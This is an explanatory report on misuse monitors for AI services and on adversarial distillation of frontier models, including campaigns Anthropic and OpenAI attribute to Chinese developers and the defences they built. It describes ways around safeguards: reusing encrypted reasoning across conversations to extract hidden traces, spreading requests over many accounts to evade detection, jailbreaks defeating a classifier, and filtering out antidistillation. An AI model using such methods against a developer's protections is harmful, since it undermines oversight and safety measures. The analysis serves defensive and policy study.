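An alarm is less useful if it comes after the damage. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the attacker's goal. Their best monitors distinguished harmful divided tasks from harmless ones very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor they tested did poorly at raising its first alarm within that period on these tasks. A high AUC is therefore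 not enough for a monitor that has to stop an attack in progress, though the transcripts were simulated and the results may not carry over exactly to real use.

### False alarms and privacy

Because misuse is rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations and 100 attacks a day. At the rates above, the 2026 monitor would catch about 66 attacks and wrongly refuse 14,700 conversations. An ordinary monitor would wrongly refuse just as many and catch 55 attacks. The 2026 monitor would probably do worse in practice, because the researchers found that its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and here harmless conversations outnumber attacks by 10,000 to one.

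For this reason, Pramod and colleagues compare monitors by how many attacks they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate. Their limit of 10% is reasonable for a benchmark but would mean up to 100,000 false alarms a day in the example.

The false alarms would probably be most common among people whose ordinary work resembles part of an attack, such as security engineers. A developer that automatically banned everyone the monitor flagged would lose many legitimate customers. Checking flagged users more closely makes much more sense, although the developer would need people to do it.

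Monitoring across requests also requires the developer to keep records and link them to a person. The 2025 benchmark paper assumes each user has a stable account and suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make switching accounts harder. Isak and Dressman propose investigating payment details, device fingerprints and IP addresses as ways to link accounts. A monitor that works across accounts may also compare a person's conversations with those of strangers.

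Keeping a checklist of components reveals less about a user than saving 30 messages, though anyone reviewing an alarm would still need to read some of the conversations. Developers could also delete old records sooner, but they would then miss attackers who work slowly.

These drawbacks are easiest to justify in a few areas where misuse could cause severe harm and the developer can vet legitimate users. They are much harder to justify for everyday programming, where there are many more innocent users and a wrong refusal can interrupt someone's work. Even a developer that accepted them would see only the requests sent to its own models, while the attacker could divide the work among several companies' models and an open model.

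## How a rival model learns from a frontier model's outputs

Kaunismaa and colleagues improved open models in one narrow technical field by training them on a frontier model's answers. A rival developer can use this method, called distillation, on a much larger scale to improve its model's general ability in programming, mathematics or tool use. Most people in the field accept that this works, but they disagree about how much of an open model's ability comes from it, partly because developers rarely publish what they trained on.

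### The stages

Suppose a company wants its model (the student) to get better at fixing bugs. It first chooses questions to ask the frontier model (the teacher). The most useful ones are bugs that the student usually fails to fix and the teacher usually fixes. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act against the practice, explains that a developer can target particular skills through its choice of questions.

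The company then sends the questions to the teacher and saves the answers. When the question is a bug to fix, the answer is usually a whole trajectory, which includes the files the teacher opened, the changes it tried and the tests it ran. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive query once and can reuse the answer in training, according to Infobae's *China usa modelos de IA de Estados Unidos para entrenar sistemas propios* (2026).

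Next, the company filters out bad answers, which is easy for bug fixes because it can run the program's tests. It will probably also remove duplicates and refusals. Infobae describes a 2024 academic example in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

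In supervised training, the student learns to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. It learns a lot from each example, but only about situations the teacher encountered. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) explains that the student's errors can therefore compound. If the student deletes the wrong file and the teacher never did, it has no example of how to recover, and its next action may make things worse. Lu also cites earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

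Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The student tries to fix bugs itself and earns a reward for each working fix, so it learns from its own mistakes. But it gets very little feedback. When an attempt of 200 actions fails, the missing reward doesn't show which action to change.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match all of its teacher's probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces this meaning to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean.

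Let x be the question and y the answer. At each position t in the answer, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability q, and the student gives it a probability p. Both depend on x and on y<t, the part of the answer already written. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

full loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y<t) × ln p(v | x, y<t)

Someone who has only the teacher's text uses a simpler loss:

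text loss = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y<t)

The text loss counts only the token yₜ that the teacher actually wrote at each position.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too". The teacher gives "salty" 60%, "hot" 30% and "cold" 10%, while the student gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. The full loss for this position is 1.29, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. If the company sees only that the teacher wrote "salty", the text loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. It would be 0.69 if the teacher had written "hot" and 1.20 if it had written "cold".

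If the company asked many times, the text losses would average 1.29 (0.6 × 1.61 + 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 1.20), the same as the full loss. Training on text alone therefore moves the student towards the same target, but each sample is noisier, so the student needs more of them.

A closed model's interface normally returns only text, so that is all an outside party has to learn from. Some interfaces also give the probabilities of a few likely tokens, out of a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000. Even a full set would be awkward to use, because different developers' models often divide text into different tokens. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, says malicious actors often have access only to outputs. Authorised distillation can also use the teacher model's probabilities or internal activity.

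Full access also allows a method that avoids the problem of compounding errors. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores each token by how likely it would have been to write that token itself. One common loss for this is the reverse KL divergence, which at each position is:

Σᵥ p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v))

The full loss above penalises the student for giving low probability to any output the teacher might produce, and a small student can't cover all of them. Reverse KL mainly penalises the student for producing outputs to which the teacher gives low probability.

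A company without the teacher's probabilities can approximate this method. It trains another model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers that this model mistakes for the teacher's. *Distillation without the dark*, by the AI hosting company Baseten, describes using this Microsoft Research technique to distil GPT-5.2 into the small open model Qwen3-4B with only eight Nvidia H200 chips.

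### Lawful distillation

Developers often distil their own models. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions, according to CNAS. Developers can also use distillation while training a single model. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today* and related interview notes, Z.ai trained GLM-5 in separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent work and general use, with distillation between rounds.

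OpenAI sells distillation tools to customers who want custom models. Anyone can also train a model on the outputs of an open-weight model whose licence allows it. Thinking Machines, an American developer, began the supervised training of its Inkling model with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. A company that trains a rival model on Claude's answers without permission therefore breaks Anthropic's terms, even if it uses the same techniques as Black Forest Labs.

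### Answers, reasoning traces and grades

A reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes while working on a problem, contains much more information about how to reach the answer than the final answer does. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares the two by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on data from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The table gives Llama's reported accuracy, as a percentage, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

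| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini traces | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Claude traces | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| GPT traces | 54.8 | 14.8 |

Training on traces raised the student's scores much more on the easier problems than on the harder ones, where it added only one to five points. The GSM8K result probably exaggerates what the student learned from the frontier models. Its score started below 1%, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to write out its working.

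Developers of closed models now mostly hide the full reasoning traces and show users summaries. A student model can still learn a lot from what remains. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on a teacher's actions and left the reasoning blank. They also trained the students to stay close to their original behaviour on text the students had written themselves. When allowed to reason again, the students reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher.

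Training Qwen3-4B on only the actions of an open teacher model raised its success rate on AppWorld, a test of multi-step tasks in simulated apps, from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. The student reached 48% when the teacher was the closed GPT-5.6 Luna and the training data included only Luna's visible outputs and the summaries from its API. Its score on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 3% to 28%. These are large gains for a small model, but they are weak evidence about how much a model already near the frontier would gain, because 28% is far below the 75% that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2.

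The teacher's own trace may not be the best training material for the student. *TraceForge* (2026) cites work showing that written reasoning does not necessarily reveal the computation behind an answer. It proposes rewriting traces in the style of the student's model family, because the student may learn more easily from the rewritten versions.

A rival can also use the frontier model as a grader. For example, if the student model converts a large program into another programming language, a simple test may miss a broken feature that a capable model would notice. CNAS describes how a developer can turn the frontier model's judgements into rewards for reinforcement learning. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, add that the frontier model can rank pairs of answers and clean and score data the rival already has. The Frontier Model Forum also lists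 asking the model to explain its grading method in full, because the explanation is also useful training data.

Unlike supervised training on a teacher's answers, grading gives the student feedback on its own attempts. Grading can also leave no teacher text in the training data, so an outsider would struggle to detect it in the finished model. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), OpenAI's usage policies have explicitly prohibited grading, ranking and filtering data for a competing model since 20 November 2026.

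### Why safeguards need not transfer

The student model learns from whatever examples the rival company collects. Answers to programming questions include very few refusals, and the company can discard those, so the student learns to program without learning much about when to refuse. Safeguards that run outside the teacher model do not transfer either. The company would have to choose to do its own safety training.

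A student model may also pick up teacher behaviour that its developer did not set out to copy. Penligent, a security company, mentions experiments in which students picked up hidden traits from a teacher's numbers, code or reasoning. It also describes a July 2026 study in which the AI company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve gpt-oss-120b at quantitative finance. The student improved at finance, but CTGT found no statistically significant transfer of DeepSeek's selective answers to sensitive questions. Safety habits could conceivably transfer as the hidden traits did, but it would be unwise to rely on this when the company collecting the data has no interest in keeping them.

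### OpenAI's test of exact reasoning traces

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported an internal study of how much exact reasoning traces add to what users can already see. Two student models started from the same pretrained model. The teacher, a model of roughly GPT-6 Astra's ability, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One student learned from its exact reasoning traces and the other from what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. OpenAI then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning.

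The researchers tested the students on two cyber tests, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro, with different inference budgets, which limit how much text a student can produce while working. The largest budget was about 520,000 tokens, weighted by type. 日本時事新聞 took these percentage scores from OpenAI's charts.

| Test, training stage and budget | Exact traces | Visible outputs and summaries |
|---|---|---|
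| ExploitBench, supervised only, largest budget | 20.3 | 13.9 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 36.0 | 26.2 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, about 16,000 tokens | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, supervised only, largest budget | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 38.4 | 30.6 |

After supervised training, the exact-trace student was generally ahead. After reinforcement learning, it led at the largest budget but trailed the other student at smaller ones, as OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* also reports. A plausible explanation is that exact traces taught the student to reason at length, which uses up a small budget. The largest budget matters more for a well-funded attacker, who can pay for long runs.

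OpenAI concludes that hiding exact traces can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results support this for long runs, but the benefit is modest. Reinforcement learning cut the exact-trace student's lead over the student that saw only summaries from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro, but widened it from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. On both tests, the summary-only student scored higher after reinforcement learning than the exact-trace student had before it.

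The study used one starting model and one training procedure, and OpenAI plans to vary both. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in hiding its models' reasoning. A more important limitation for the debate over distillation is that both students learned from the teacher, so the difference between them measures only what exact traces add. Measuring the full effect of distillation would require a student trained without a teacher.

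### How much of the short lag comes from distillation

#### Distillation as the main cause

According to Infobae, a US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. CNAS takes a similar view, arguing that several well-run companies would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it did not help them. It adds that China has a relatively small industry supplying expert-written training data, so Chinese developers may be getting that data from American models instead.

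The argument from effort shows only that distillation is worth its cost, and because that cost is low, a company might sensibly distil just to save a few weeks of work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American developer Zyphra, explains China's small data industry differently. It says that China has plenty of experts who could write the data, but that querying a model is much cheaper and easier, and that Zyphra distils for the same reason.

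CNAS also argues from the volume of data extracted. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's allegations contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the supervised training of R1. CNAS says that the extracted data would exceed this "by orders of magnitude" even if the three accused companies divided it equally. But an equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as much. The shares were also very unequal, since MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. This is still a lot of data, but its volume is weak evidence of how much it improved the models.

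Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a better reason to think that rivals are copying in some way. Most major innovations have come from the developers with the most computing power, so those with less are unlikely to be keeping up by inventing things faster. But they can copy published ideas as well as outputs. Chinese industry sources credit better algorithms and model designs for part of the progress, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation.

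#### Distillation as a head start

The Zyphra researcher argues that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the large improvements come from the reinforcement learning itself.

A head start from distillation can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning, because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward and learns almost nothing from it. Suppose the student makes 16 independent attempts at each problem. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it has a 1.6% chance of solving a given problem at least once and so having a success to learn from. If distillation raises the success rate to 5% per attempt, that chance rises to 56%.

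*OPDSearch+* (Wang, 2026) found an effect of this kind in a 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions using a search engine. After distillation followed by reinforcement learning, the model beat earlier models of the same size trained with reinforcement learning alone, by 13.1% on one test and 8.5% on another. Wang used an open teacher's full probabilities, so a company with only the teacher's text might gain less. OpenAI's results fit the same pattern, because both of its student models improved greatly during reinforcement learning.

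CTGT's finance study suggests that the head start can also be small. A version of gpt-oss-120b that learned from hints it had generated itself did nearly as well as the version taught by DeepSeek V4 Flash. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training open models on their own answers helped little or did harm. The benefit of a teacher probably depends on how far ahead of the student it is, and Claude may have been much further ahead of those models than DeepSeek was of gpt-oss.

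The head-start explanation fits these experiments best, though none of them used a student close to the frontier. Under this explanation, distillation could still account for much of the short lag if a developer would otherwise need several more months to make its model good enough for reinforcement learning to work well.

#### Distillation as a source of weak spots

A student model that learns from selected tasks might do well on those and badly on others. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House argued that models distilled without permission do not match the original's full performance but appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Kimi K3 may be an example, as it is weak at building exploits, an area where Anthropic blocks requests.

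CNAS finds a similar pattern among Chinese models in general. They come closer to American models on technical tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this, but CNAS also gives an equally good explanation, that developers with limited resources concentrate on skills they can sell.

More recent results weaken the case that these weak spots last. Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the memorandum's claim was no longer consistently true, citing GLM 5.1's hacking ability. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits only weeks after Kimi K3's poor result. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GLM-5.3 was also the only model to find every planted vulnerability in A Security's newly built web applications at least once in three runs. Weak spots may therefore be real at release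 but easy to repair with further training, at least in subjects where a computer can check whether an attempt worked.

### What data would separate these explanations

The most informative experiment would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. If distillation is the main cause of the short lag, the model without it should remain well behind even after the same amount of reinforcement learning. If distillation mainly gives a head start, extra reinforcement learning should close most of the gap, and the amount needed would measure the head start. If distillation leaves weak spots, the two models should differ a lot on tasks like those in the distilled data and very little on others.

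CNAS says outsiders can't run this experiment because they have neither the Chinese developers' starting models nor their data. A full-scale version would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers could run a smaller version by adding a student model trained without a teacher to an experiment like OpenAI's, although the results might not hold for larger models.

It would also help if developers published how many tokens they took from each teacher and at which stage of training. Even that might not show where an ability came from. Lambert notes that strong open models now serve as teachers, so a model whose developer has never queried Claude could still acquire some of Claude's abilities from another company's distilled model.

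Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would set some Chinese developers back only temporarily, and would hurt independent ones more than large technology companies with their own data. If OpenAI and Anthropic succeed in blocking distillation, researchers could test this by checking whether Chinese developers fall further behind, which ones do and for how long. But Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, so a slowdown over the following year could come from either the chip restrictions or the loss of distillation. Comparing Chinese developers that distilled heavily with others that had similar chips but did not distill would help to separate the two effects.

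## Reported distillation campaigns and developers' countermeasures

American developers can try to stop distillation without first settling how much rivals gain from it. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on several distillation campaigns against their models and on the defences they built in response. They could count requests on their own servers but had to infer who sent them and why. Both compete with the companies they accuse, and they have published very little that an outsider could check.

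### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic's February 2026 figures of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts depend partly on judgement. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher who described the case to a US Senate committee, described the exchanges as interactions that Anthropic had judged to be distillation attempts. That judgement is difficult because the traffic came through resellers. Anthropic says one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

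The evidence for naming each company also varied. Anthropic linked over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and says it traced the accounts to specific researchers there. In Moonshot's case, details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic matched the timing of the traffic to the company's public product plans. Anthropic was still monitoring that traffic when it released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half of it to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly, so the match with MiniMax's product plans is better evidence that the company was training a model.

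Anthropic published totals, descriptions and an approximate example of a prompt, but no logs. Publishing logs could expose other customers and show distillers how they were detected, but an independent auditor could examine the logs in private.

Many people reacted to the February announcement with scepticism. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that critics brought up Anthropic's own use of other people's work, including the books behind its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns happened. At that point, Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits, in which the accused companies could have challenged the evidence.

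In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts at 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the allegations to seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

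The September figure for Alibaba was over 151 million exchanges between May and July, from more than 3,500 accounts. This can't be added to the June figure because the periods overlap. The June figure covered about seven times as many accounts but a fifth as many exchanges, possibly because Anthropic grouped the accounts differently. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the 3,500 accounts all used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning, which led Anthropic to treat them as one operation.

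A shared prompt is strong evidence that the accounts belonged together, but it does not show who ran them. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used the reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This is presumably also an inference, since Anthropic can't observe Alibaba's training runs directly. It may be well founded, because Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure, and those conversations could have revealed a lot about the training.

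Anthropic made a different allegation against Moonshot and DeepSeek, saying that both passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them and returned Claude's answers. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, and it attributes more than 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July. It attributes 12.1 million to DeepSeek in just 14 days of July, about 80 times its February total for the company. The increase could reflect more activity by DeepSeek, better detection by Anthropic, or both.

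A company might forward requests only to give its customers better answers, which is not distillation. Anthropic alleges that both developers also trained on the responses, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Whether or not they did, customers who thought they were using a Chinese model may have had sensitive information sent to an American company. Exame reports that Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

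#### Replies and corroboration

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar allegations by US security agencies on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the claims lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The second point is true, but it does not answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's researchers also disputed earlier allegations about R1.

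American developers have also distilled from competitors. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says that xAI distilled from OpenAI's models and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight ones. The Nvidia case is the weaker parallel to the Chinese campaigns, because open-weight licences often permit distillation. These examples weaken the suggestion that the Chinese companies' conduct was uniquely improper, but they don't make fake accounts acceptable.

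Other developers have reported similar activity. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a campaign of over 100,000 requests against Google's Gemini and a memo to Congress in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods. Anthropic says that industry partners saw some of the same actors on their platforms. These reports make it more likely that large-scale distillation is happening, but the companies share a commercial interest in the claim, and their agreement does little to confirm any particular number.

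### OpenAI's July campaign

On 30 September, OpenAI described a much smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. It began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that followed the same extraction pattern. Further investigation found related activity among more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI had shut this down by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

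OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation". The company said it was unclear whether one actor was behind all of it. It attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot, which does not establish that Moonshot ordered the work.

OpenAI gave no technical evidence for that attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons", according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI did not disclose which models the users targeted, how many users had links to Moonshot, or how often they succeeded.

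The campaign's value depends heavily on its success rate. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers selected only about 5,000 answers for their training set, so 16,000 successful extractions could have been valuable, while a few dozen would probably have achieved almost nothing.

In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial does not rule out a later attempt to collect data for another model.

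Independent researchers had separately found related weaknesses in the systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses were real. These findings are good evidence that the attack was possible, but they do not show who carried it out.

### The October report about GPT-6 Astra

In October, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train new models. It cited unnamed people with direct knowledge. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* identifies the models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. It says none of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters.

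OpenAI began releasing Astra only in September, and DeepSeek released its upgrade on 17 October. The short interval isn't a strong reason to dismiss the report, because a company can use new data in the last stages of training and MiniMax allegedly switched teacher models in a day. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* says nobody has published logs, account records or training data to support the claim.

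In November, OpenAI attributed some extraction attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKDIARIO. That makes the October report somewhat more plausible. But it doesn't establish how much data the attempts yielded or how much that data improved any model, so "relied heavily" remains unconfirmed.

### Why detection has to look at groups of accounts

The campaigns varied widely in how heavily they used each account. The averages below are the reported exchanges divided by the reported accounts, and the daily figures assume that every account was active throughout the campaign.

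| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February account | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Period not given |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 3,500 | 43,000 | 470 |
| Z.ai, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
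| OpenAI's campaign, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

A limit of 500 requests a day would not have stopped the average account in any campaign for which the table gives a daily figure. Stopping the average account in Moonshot's operation would have required a limit below six requests a day, which would make the service useless to paying customers. With four requests per user, OpenAI's campaign would have been almost impossible to detect from each account's request volume alone.

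The content of a single request may not reveal that it is part of a distillation campaign. Anthropic gives the example of an ordinary-looking instruction to analyse data carefully, which becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about distillation in general, because honest users also ask models to explain, grade and criticise work.

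If one ordinary user in 100,000 uses an unusual wording on a given day, about ten people on a service with a million users should use it that day. If 4,000 do, they are almost certainly connected. The connection could still be innocent, because a popular plug-in might insert the same text for everyone who installs it. The developer needs further evidence, such as shared payment cards, synchronised activity or a common network.

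Forwarding real customers' requests makes this kind of detection harder, because the requests are as varied as any other customers' and people send them at normal times for normal reasons. A fixed instruction attached to each request, or the network that carries the requests, could still reveal the operation.

### Protecting the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate on protecting reasoning traces, which their interfaces show only in summary. The interface sometimes also gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of the trace, which the software sends back with the next request so that the developer does not have to store it. The July attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and tried to get a model to reveal it there.

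OpenAI has since restricted the reuse of encrypted reasoning across users, organisations and model families. Anthropic also controls how this data moves between accounts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. These limits seem worthwhile because most honest customers have little reason to move encrypted reasoning into another customer's account. To work, however, they have to apply everywhere the model is available, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI was still extending its protections to versions hosted by partners.

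OpenAI and Anthropic also use classifiers. OpenAI's system can hold back part of an answer while it checks for exposed reasoning. Anthropic has a two-stage classifier and reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifier would wrongly block fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests.

#### The reported reductions

In November, OpenAI reported that it was much harder to extract reasoning from GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards than from GPT-6 Astra with its original ones. The tests used automated attackers built on six models, which adapted to the system's responses. Their average success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2% when they sought reasoning from an earlier request. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*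 also reports.

OpenAI reported these results from its own internal test. If they applied to a campaign of 16,000 attempts on earlier reasoning, the number of successes would fall from 8,640 to 32, too few to be much use for general training. But a real attacker who found one dependable method would keep using it, and the average success rate would then not predict their results well. OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

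The original 54.0% is striking because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after stopping the July campaign. The figure makes the October report about Astra easier to believe. OKDIARIO says OpenAI is applying some of the newer protections to Astra too.

On 12 October, Anthropic said its new safeguards had reduced the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted by a factor of 10 to 100 (*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, The Straits Times). This figure is also self-reported, but it has the advantage of describing real traffic rather than a test.

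Anthropic can count only the distillation it recognises, so it could record a reduction when distillers have only become better at hiding. The range of 90% to 99% is also wide. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell in the same proportion, about 15 million would remain after a 90% cut, nearly as many as in the whole February case, and 1.5 million after a 99% cut. Extracted reasoning could also fall without a similar drop in ordinary answers, from which a student model can still learn.

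Anthropic says the new system is about as robust as its protection against bioweapons misuse. But the strongest jailbreak in Zhu and colleagues' study nearly always got past Anthropic's biology classifier, so the comparison is encouraging about casual attackers but less so about a company with a dedicated team.

### Blocking accounts and sharing warnings

Anthropic has strengthened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most often. OpenAI has tightened its sign-up process. Neither company has published data on how much these checks help. The checks probably don't stop a determined company, which can pay other people to open accounts, but they can make each account more expensive.

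Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, and OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands every week. These figures measure the developers' effort more than their success, because distillers can replace accounts. Just Security reports that new accounts appeared within hours of one round of bans by Anthropic.

Bans can still be worthwhile if they come quickly. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic now often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. Suppose an account costs $5 (an invented price) and sends 470 requests a day, the average in Alibaba's larger campaign. An account that lasts for 43,000 requests adds about a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each request. An account banned after two hours sends only 39 requests and adds about 13 cents to each. At that rate, collecting 16 million exchanges would take about 410,000 accounts and $2 million. A large company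 could afford that, but might struggle to get so many accounts.

Anthropic also limits usage and charges persistent abusers for blocked requests. It says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Losing revenue gives it a reason not to ban carelessly, although it also benefits if the bans slow a competitor.

When one developer tightens its defences, distillers can switch to another developer's models. Sources for the October report said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI. Anthropic's figure of a 90% to 99% reduction could therefore overstate the fall in distillation across the industry, even if it is accurate for Claude.

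This is the main argument for sharing indicators of an attack, such as network addresses and prompt patterns. OpenAI passed its findings from the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels, and says it also shares indicators with other model providers. Anthropic shares them with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. A second developer could then recognise a campaign sooner, unless the distillers had already changed their accounts and prompts.

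Attackers can also move between one developer's models, as Z.ai reportedly did. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to obtain hacking ability from Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences too difficult to get past and turned to Opus 4.6. The case partly supports Javaheri and colleagues' view that restrictions in a narrow, dangerous field are a sensible defence, because Fable's safeguards apparently worked. But Z.ai still released GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own exploit test. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's October allegations.

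### Altered and marked answers

A developer could also let a suspected distiller continue but make the answers less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposed one way to do this. A model often has several reasonable options for the next token. The method adjusts the choice among them so that a student model trained on the text performs worse, while the original model still mostly reaches the right answers.

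In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, Zico Kolter, who helped develop the method, described a setting in which the teacher still scored 80%. Training on the teacher's altered text reduced the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. Most of the reasoning looked normal, but it included oddities such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. Kolter acknowledged that someone could probably write a filter to get around the method.

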